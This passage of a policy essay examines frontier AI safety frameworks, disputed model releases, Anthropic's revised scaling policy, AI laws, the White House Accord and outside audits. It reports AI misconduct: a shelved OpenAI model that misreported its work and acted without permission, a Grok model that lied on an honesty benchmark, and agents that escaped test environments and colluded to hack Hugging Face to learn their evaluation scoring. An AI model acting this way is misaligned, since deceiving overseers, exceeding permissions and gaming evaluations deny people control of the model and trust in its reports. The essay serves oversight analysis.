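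OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. The company had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which drew on the Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the Journal's own story, reports two reasons given by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

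Neither reason is a capability threshold. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*), but outsiders could not see where the bar was. The framework may still have contributed to the decision. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had written that models with Astra's hacking ability must meet a very high standard of alignment, or reliably doing what people intend. GPT-6.1 Astra was better at completing long tasks alone, so OpenAI may well have held it to the same standard.

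OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. A model that misreports its own work is a bad product, and OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra to sell. Even so, the company withheld a finished model days or weeks before the planned launch because of its own test results. A company that treated safety testing as a formality would not have done this, whatever rule its staff had in mind.

### Three disputed releases

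*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher, the Midas Project) describes three releases where a written rule seemed to apply, but the company argued that the rule did not apply or that the company had already complied.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical. According to Gallagher, treating the model as High should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning harmful actions the model takes on its own initiative. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

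OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended to require these safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods. It did not think that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but said it had no robust way to measure the ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another critic, thought the clause was unambiguous.

How a developer handles uncertainty can matter more than the threshold. Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company made the safeguards depend on something it could not measure well, then resolved the uncertainty in its own favour. Anthropic was similarly uncertain about Opus 4, but its rule required it to add protection in that case. OpenAI took the stricter approach in August, when it restricted work on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level.

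The Google case depends on what counts as a new model. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had also run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the launch was safe.

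A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. If so, the public used the model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. Google may have kept its promise, since the clause the Midas Project quotes requires evaluations but does not mention publishing them. Some of the higher score may also come from letting a model work longer on each question. But a mode that makes a model much better at reasoning could also make it better at dangerous tasks, so it needs testing whether or not the underlying model is new. An outsider could not have told from Google's two answers alone whether the tests came before or after the launch.

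xAI, the developer of the Grok models, had the clearest rule. In August 2025 it published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. About a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding.

xAI's argument for exempting a coding model would be more convincing if it had written the exemption into its framework before it had the score. Honesty also matters in coding, because a programmer needs to know whether the model ran the tests it reports. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that links a threshold breach to the release decision, and concluded that the thresholds were in effect not binding.

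xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Perhaps the limit had made the company train a more honest model. But a result just inside a limit also deserves a second look, as the Gujarat auditors' pollution readings did. One score is too little evidence to choose between these explanations, and somebody outside xAI would have to repeat the test.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

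A company can also avoid breaking a rule by removing it in advance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which does not contain that promise. This table draws on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a detailed comparison by Williams and Freund published by GovAI.

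| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | An implied promise to pause if safeguards were inadequate, with an escape clause | No promise to pause |
| Safeguards for future models | Requirements for two levels beyond current abilities | Requirements for the next level only |
| Protection of weights from state-backed thieves | Anthropic's own commitment at higher levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
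| AI that can do AI research | A written case that risks are acceptable once a model can replace a junior researcher | A higher threshold, and the written case is only a recommendation |
| Public reporting | A report with each major model | The same, with a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

Anthropic kept its existing Level 3 safeguards and promised to maintain them regardless of what competitors do. It also promised to try to match any competitor's safeguard that is more effective and costs about the same. The old promise had been weaker than many people thought, because since its second version the RSP had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection.

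Few outsiders seem to have read it that way. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had explicitly presented the RSP as a commitment people should hold the company to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asks how far Anthropic benefited from people who relied on the promise. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it would pause alone.

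The new documents resemble CSF profiles. A Risk Report, like a current profile, describes the current state of Anthropic's models and safeguards, and the Roadmap, like a target profile, lists goals. Anthropic also promises to discuss the gaps between its own safeguards and what it recommends for the industry. Its framework, which was built on conditions and promised actions, has therefore moved closer to one in which an organisation describes itself and sets its own targets.

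Anthropic's new policy has also taken on some of the CSF's weaknesses. Anthropic chooses the goals, judges its own progress and decides which parts of a report to withhold. The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has removed a significant part of the text, though a third party also checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures. Some goals would be easy to meet without making anything more secure, such as the goal in Anthropic (2026), the announcement of the policy, to "launch" ambitious research projects on security. Another goal is to develop a method of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme do. That goal is better because somebody could count the results.

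### The pressure to find nothing dangerous

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, says the change was made partly because the old promises were affecting Anthropic's judgement. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross two higher thresholds, one for weapons and one for the automation of AI research, within about two years. People generally understood the RSP to require protection against state-backed thieves at that point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something with much the same effect.

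Finding that a model had crossed either line could therefore have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. We have only his account, but employees rarely volunteer that their company had a strong motive to misjudge its own products.

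Defence contractors face the opposite temptation, to inflate their scores, because an honest score may lose them a contract. But a developer that understates a model's abilities is much harder to catch. MORSECORP's consultant could count the missing controls, but no similar count can show whether a model would substantially help somebody make a weapon. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity", in which its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but passing them does not prove that the models are dangerous. Slower studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. In this zone, staff can favour the answer that suits the developer without writing anything false.

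A stricter promise can therefore make a company's assessment less honest, because a finding of danger would require more of the company. One remedy is to require safeguards whenever the company cannot rule out the danger. This worked for Opus 4, where Anthropic considered the burden reasonable. But if the required safeguard is a pause of several years, the company is instead under pressure to conclude that it can rule out the danger.

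Version 3.0 uses a different remedy, reducing the consequences a company faces for answering honestly. Australian departments did seem to report more honestly once they could admit to partial progress, but their scale had concrete conditions and auditors tested some of the claims. Without these checks, milder consequences for reporting bad news may leave the company with less reason to act on it.

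Mythos was the first model Anthropic assessed under the new policy. Anthropic reported that the risk from misaligned behaviour was very low but higher than for earlier models. It also concluded that Mythos had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but with less confidence than for any previous model. Mythos had improved faster than the earlier trend, which Anthropic put down to causes other than help from AI. These statements are fairly candid, as version 3.0 was supposed to encourage, and they did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything.

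### Does it help if one company stops?

Karnofsky's case against the old promise also depends on the claim that a pause by one company would achieve little. Every leading developer contributes to the total risk from AI. He believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. The company that paused would fall behind and, Anthropic argues in the RSP, lose its ability to do safety research and influence events.

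Some invented numbers show where the disagreement lies. Suppose three companies each cause a 1% risk of catastrophe per year, or about 3% in total. If one stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 2%, a worthwhile reduction. But if its customers and researchers move to the other two, and the risk from each rises by more than half a percentage point, the pause has increased the total risk. Whether a pause helps therefore depends on how strongly the other companies respond, which nobody has measured.

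A pause might also help by warning others. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal that could have prompted others to act. They doubt that a report would have the same effect if the company admitted that the risks were unacceptable and released the model anyway. Karnofsky replies that a warning needs convincing evidence, and that companies will probably spend a long time unable to show whether the risk is low or high. A company that paused during that time might seem to be raising a false alarm.

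The weakness of Karnofsky's argument is that every developer can use it. If each company continues because the others would continue, none stops, even if all would prefer a general pause. Gallagher cites a 2024 article by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development by July 2026, but only if companies in several countries stopped together on terms that everyone could verify.

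Karnofsky also wrote in February that he did not believe such a policy would make any leading company pause or slow development significantly on its own. OpenAI's conduct since then is a partial exception. The company interrupted some training for two weeks, held back certain larger runs for longer and gave up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, without waiting for its competitors to do the same. These delays were short, and the framework was at most one of several causes. But they suggest that a promise to delay a model until it passes a specific test is more realistic than a promise to stop for as long as safety requires. Williams and Freund at first disliked the loss of the pause commitment, but came to prefer honesty about such limits to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept.

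### Why there is no breach regression for AI

Angst and colleagues had thousands of hospitals and 938 breaches to study, whereas only twelve AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks. If those frameworks have been in place for two years on average, that makes 24 company-years, during which no AI model has caused a catastrophe of the kind the frameworks mainly address.

A record of 24 company-years without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is low. If each company had the same independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of seeing none in that time would be (1 − *p*)²⁴, which falls below 5% only when *p* is above about 12%. The record is therefore compatible with a yearly risk per company of anything from zero to about 12%.

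Measuring a framework's effect would take far more data. Suppose frameworks cut the yearly risk per company from 1% to 0.5%, which would be a major success. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need roughly 4,700 company-years with frameworks and as many without. Twelve companies would take almost 400 years to produce the data with frameworks alone.

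A study of the frameworks' effects would lack a comparison group, because the leading American developers all have frameworks. Companies without one, such as DeepSeek and Mistral, differ from them in size, model capabilities and the laws that apply to them. The frameworks also change too often to study. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some versions include a promise to pause and others don't, a difference that a researcher would miss by recording only that Anthropic "had a framework".

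Researchers could instead count smaller, more common incidents, such as an AI agent acting without permission or a user getting past a safeguard. But, as with breaches, the companies that look hardest for them would report the most.

Comparing decisions within a single company is more promising. Anthropic had a written threshold for biological weapons but none for cyberattacks, so comparing how it handled the two risks gives a rough idea of what the threshold added. The comparison is only rough because the risks differ and the decisions came almost a year apart. A better one would use dated internal records to show when a company chose its pass mark, when it saw the test results, and whether it changed the pass mark in between. Those dates would settle most of what outsiders still dispute about GPT-6.1 Astra and the Deep Think update, but only the companies have them.

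## Outside checks on frontier AI developers

The dates on Google's test records would show whether the company evaluated the updated Deep Think before or after launching it. Laws in California and the European Union now hold developers accountable for what they write in their safety frameworks, and a New York law will do so from January 2027. Six American companies have also promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors. But few of these arrangements would let an outsider see the test records.

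### Laws built on the companies' own documents

| | Who writes the standard | Who checks | What they can see | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer, on topics the law lists | The state attorney general, if a breach comes to light | The published framework, incident reports and summaries of internal risk | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer, in more detail | A new state office and the attorney general | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
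| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Experts wrote the Code, and the developer writes its own framework under it | The European Commission, and evaluators the developer engages | Documents and the model itself | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. A developer counts as large if it has trained a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must cover subjects such as risk assessment and the security of model weights, but the company decides what to promise. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for laboratory staff, explains that these promises are then legally binding. If a company let one person approve a copy of its weights, it would break the law if it had promised that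 two people would approve every copy, but probably not if it had promised only "appropriate access controls".

No Californian agency routinely inspects developers, so the state relies on what they report. Developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of any catastrophic risks they have found in their internal use of models. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. SB 53 counts unauthorised access to a model's weights as an incident only when it leads to death or injury, so developers would not have to report a theft of weights if nobody had yet been hurt. The EU Code requires them to report the same theft within five days.

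New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53, but it requires a more detailed framework and gives developers 72 hours to report most incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul's office announced the penalties and the new oversight office when she signed the law in December 2025. Both states had considered making developers hire outside evaluators. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, New York dropped the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the bill was final, so developers in California need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois kept the requirement in S.B. 315, which it approved in 2026.

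The EU's AI Act covers more models, because its threshold for the strictest duties is 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's. The Act gives little detail on how to comply. Developers can follow the Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, or demonstrate compliance another way, as Meta has chosen to. Signatories write their own frameworks, but the Code sets some minimum requirements. Their security must protect against non-state attackers and insiders, including a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company.

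The Code is also the only one of the three to describe what an outside evaluator needs. It recommends at least 20 business days with a model before release, along with computing power, documentation and, where security permits, access to the model's internal workings and written reasoning. Evaluators may also need a version with most of its safeguards removed, because a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests can look less capable than it is. Twenty business days is long enough for many automated tests, but not for the slow human studies that Anthropic considers necessary when quick tests are inconclusive.

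A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if it can't find a qualified evaluator or if its new model is similarly safe to an existing one. The second exception may well cause disputes, because a developer could argue, as Google did about Deep Think, that it has already tested the underlying model.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported that month. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

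The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Some lawyers argue that this exclusion covers tests like these. If they are right, the Commission has the least power over a model before it reaches the market, when its developer is also least sure what it can do.

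The penalties differ even more than they appear to in the table. Gallagher noted that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At $20 billion a year, the company would take in $1 million, the most SB 53 allows for one violation, in about 26 minutes. A fine of 3 per cent of that revenue would be $600 million.

If delaying a model for safety tests would cost a company $80 million (an invented figure), a $1 million fine would not deter it from skipping the tests, even if it were certain to be caught. A $600 million fine would deter it if it thought the chance of paying was above about 13%. Real companies also worry about their reputations and private lawsuits, and the Commission's power to take a model off the market may deter them more than any fine. But SB 53's fines alone give a developer little reason to keep an expensive promise.

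### Anthropic's two frameworks

A law that penalizes companies for breaking their commitments also gives them a reason to commit to less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) to comply with the law and kept its RSP as a separate, voluntary policy.

Gallagher criticises the FCF as much thinner than the RSP because it defines tiers of risk without tying binding safeguards to them. Anthropic is therefore legally bound only by its vague promises, not its detailed ones. Gallagher considers this case more important than the disputed releases by OpenAI, Google and xAI because it reveals a kind of failure that current laws cannot address.

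Anthropic said in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that much of the FCF reflected practices it had followed for years, and that the document covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. It said it would keep the RSP to set out what it believed best practice should be, including where this went beyond or differed from the law.

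This is a reasonable purpose for a second document. If Anthropic could have had only one, its lawyers might well have insisted on the less detailed one, and outsiders would know less about the company's intentions. When the SEC sued SolarWinds, security chiefs similarly worried that candid documents would become legal liabilities. But nobody can fine a company for missing a voluntary deadline, such as the one in the RSP that critics relied on when they argued that Anthropic had published its account of Mythos's risks late.

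The separation probably made less difference to Anthropic's most controversial change, dropping its promise to pause. SB 53 lets a developer revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so Anthropic could have removed the promise even from a legally binding document.

Gallagher expects that an auditor would find Anthropic in compliance with the FCF, because the document is easy to comply with. Auditors were able to fail the National Archives of Australia because the government had defined an approved program and an up-to-date operating system. The FCF has far fewer requirements like these for an auditor to test.

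### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind. The companies promised to monitor their models' risks, establish internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

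The Accord has no legal force. Duball reported it under the headline *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

The original text had no deadlines, but the White House published some after a meeting on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report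 in The Jerusalem Post, one purpose of the controls is to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", which is a sensible starting point after the summer's break-ins.

Each company picks its own auditor and presumably pays for the audit. None of the dated commitments requires anyone to publish the auditor's findings, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor.

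The auditors are also due a month before the standards, which is awkward. An auditor could use that month to help the company write better standards, but would then have to judge its own advice. Desai (2026) raises this conflict, among several others, in *Schellman CEO*. The Accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could fulfil the same promise with audits of very different quality.

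Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from a rule that favoured accredited assessors. But the scope problem Desai describes is familiar from cybersecurity. An auditor who agrees to examine only a company's public products will miss the models its own staff use, just as the medical billing firm's profile could omit the old server. Customers who hear that the company passed an audit may never learn what the auditor left out.

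### What outside reviewers have done so far

Outsiders have examined AI developers without any law requiring it. METR has tested models for several companies and says it does not take payment for this work, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Working without payment removes the most obvious incentive to please the companies, but METR still needs their permission to see anything that isn't public.

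METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025 shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of this permission. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's written reasoning and answered questions about how it had trained the model. METR could not check all of the answers, so its conclusions depended partly on trusting them. METR also disclosed, in *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. We have no evidence that this review changed a finding, but readers would have more confidence in a report that OpenAI could not have blocked. SaferAI found no company willing to guarantee in its framework that evaluators could publish without such approval.

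In October 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. METR agreed with the main conclusion, that the risk was very low, but disputed parts of the argument. The review was closer to an audit than a model test is, because METR examined the company's reasoning about its own safety. But METR had worked with Anthropic before. It had introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks and helped develop Anthropic's first one.

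After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. No scorecard based on published documents could have found this. But the investigation came after the failure, and studying one incident can't show how often smaller failures go unnoticed.

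The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, wants auditors to examine whole companies regularly. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 resembles the limited outside testing that leading developers already arrange. At Level 4, auditors would have enough access to detect deliberate deception, and governments could rely on the results to verify compliance with a treaty. AVERI recommends Level 1 for frontier developers in general and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

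An assurance level rates the audit, whereas a CSF tier rates the organisation, so a company with excellent safeguards might have only a Level 1 audit, and auditors doing a Level 3 audit might find terrible safeguards. Readers could use the levels to judge how much to trust an auditor's verdict, and the White House Accord currently leaves out this information. But a developer could still advertise its assurance level as a safety grade, as organisations have done with the CSF tiers.

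*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposes a narrower review, in which an outsider checks only whether a company has followed its own framework. In the Deep Think case, the reviewer would ask for the evaluation dates, the launch date and the name of the person who approved the launch. For xAI's honesty limit, the reviewer would repeat the test. Such a review would take much less time than judging how dangerous a model is, and a company could start immediately because it requires no agreed industry standard. Anthropic's current policy already provides for a yearly check of this kind.

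A compliance review can't fix a weak framework, however. A reviewer could confirm that a company had followed every word of the FCF without establishing whether the FCF would keep anyone safe. The reviewer might also have to interpret disputed wording, as with GPT-5.3-Codex. The report would be most useful if it included both the company's reading and the reviewer's, so that readers could see when a company had passed only because of a generous interpretation.

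### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers with limited access depend on employees who will tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found violations of its rules on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

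The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that messages about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher assigned to brief an evaluator can still disclose information that company rules forbid sharing, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who embarrass it. To judge, we would need to see the rules, the messages and how OpenAI had treated similar cases before.

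Whoever is right, the case exposes a weakness in the legal protection for insiders. SB 53 protects California employees who work on risk if they report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger to certain recipients. Kodama and Chen list these as the state attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors and colleagues responsible for managing the risk. A broader state law protects any employee who reports a violation to a government agency or to someone in the company with the authority to correct it. Neither list includes a private evaluator such as METR. An employee who took a concern to METR would apparently have less protection than one who took it to the attorney general, even though METR might understand it better.

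SB 53 also does not offer insiders a share of the fines. The MORSECORP whistleblower received $851,000, not far below the maximum fine California could collect from an AI developer for one violation. New York removed all whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act, according to CSIS.

Companies could reduce the risk of such disputes by agreeing in writing, before a review begins, on what staff may tell the evaluator. The agreement could also let the evaluator interview employees without their managers present. OpenAI would then have a clear rule to enforce if somebody leaked trade secrets, and its staff would know what they could tell the evaluator without losing their jobs.

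### Comparing these checks with the cybersecurity record

Experience with CMMC, Gujarat's pollution audits and the British and Australian reviews suggests six conditions for a credible check. The EU's arrangements come closest to meeting them.

| Condition | SB 53 | EU Code and AI Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard the company did not write | No | In part | No |
| Tests of working safeguards | Not required | Required in part, and the Commission can test models | Promised, with no stated method |
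| Independent selection and payment of assessors | No assessor required | No, except for the Commission's own evaluations | No |
| Qualified assessors | – | Required in general terms | Not defined |
| Correction of false ratings | Possible through a lawsuit | The Commission can demand information and changes | No procedure |
| Sanctions | Small fines | Large fines and limits on sale | None |

The table lists formal powers, which may go unused, and the Commission has had its powers for only four months. The Pentagon also had a detailed standard, trained assessors and the threat of lost contracts, but it suspended the private assessments before they became a general requirement.

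The selection of assessors would be the easiest part to improve. In Gujarat, auditors reported truthfully far more often after researchers assigned them at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked their work. The six companies in the Accord could likewise pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors. If they all intended to hire strict auditors anyway, they would lose little.

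Audits would also be easier to check in AI because there are far fewer companies to assess. CMMC would have needed so many assessments that the government could have rechecked only a small sample. With six AI companies, each needing one auditor, the government could afford to send a second team to every company to repeat a few of the most important tests and compare the results.

Finding qualified people will be harder. An auditor of a frontier developer must understand both how models behave and how to gather evidence about an organisation, and Desai observes that expertise in one does not qualify someone in the other. The American accountants' association has begun to combine the two in a joint scheme for AI agents, which pairs a conventional examination of controls with quarterly technical tests. Quarterly tests suit products that change every few months much better than CMMC's three-year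 certificate would.

The choice of evaluators has also become political. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the research on AI risk. Shared funders and friends could affect these evaluators' judgement, though the ties don't show that their findings are wrong. Auditors chosen by the White House would be independent of the companies but perhaps not of the administration, which wants American developers to stay ahead of China. Assigning evaluators at random from a mixed pool and publishing their conflicts of interest would limit both problems.

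### Should the law wait for better standards?

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy whose argument Gallagher summarises, considers it a strength that SB 53 prescribes so little. He argues that AI changes too fast for legislators to know which safeguards are best, so the people who build it should work that out. OpenAI's experience gives this some support, since the company came to consider its own framework obsolete within three years. A law copying that framework would have been just as obsolete and much harder to change.

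Even the simple numerical thresholds in today's laws are becoming outdated. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that only three models exceeded California's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Anthropic had no models above the threshold but published its FCF anyway. Outsiders have to estimate how much computation a model used because developers rarely disclose it, so a regulator may not know which companies the law covers.

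Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write the technical standards, but doesn't want developers to write them either. American accounting standards come from a private expert board that a federal regulator oversees. For AI, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the outcomes and licenses competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. This would keep the rules flexible, but it could repeat the mistake made in Gujarat if developers could choose the most lenient licensed body. The government would have to recheck the bodies' work and withdraw licences from those that missed too much.

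Legislators can also require good records without first settling technical questions such as which dangers matter most or how capable the next model will be. A law could require developers to record when they chose a pass mark, when they saw the result and who approved the release, and to let an outsider read those records.

Developers object that outside access creates security risks. An evaluator who holds a copy of a model without safeguards is another target for thieves, and a published report could tell attackers which defences are weak. These are good reasons to keep evaluators on the developer's own computers and to publish only part of what they find, but weaker reasons to refuse a review altogether, since a reviewer can check dates and approvals without access to the model's weights. CMMC's assessors had to meet the same 110 requirements as the companies they assessed, and AI evaluators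 could face an equivalent rule.

Cost is a serious objection for smaller developers. A full audit costing $5 million (another invented figure) would take 1% of annual revenue from a company making $500 million, but only 0.025% from one making $20 billion. SB 53 avoids much of this problem by reserving its strictest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. However, a smaller company could build something dangerous without being subject to those duties. Governor Newsom gave this gap as a reason for vetoing an earlier California bill in 2024, and the EU addresses it by letting its AI Office designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk.

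Large companies can also shape the rules to suit themselves. CSIS finds that largely the same few developers have commented on every major proposal, and that the American bills that became law were the ones that resembled existing industry practice. The Accord goes further by letting the six companies set the minimum standards for internal controls. They could make those standards easy for all six to meet, or so demanding that only a company with thousands of engineers could comply. Independent experts wrote the EU Code after consulting the companies, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

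The state laws may not last, because in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override them. Gallagher notes that the White House proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification in their place. If Congress followed that advice, American oversight of these companies' frameworks would depend mainly on the Accord, under which nobody can fine a company for firing its auditor.
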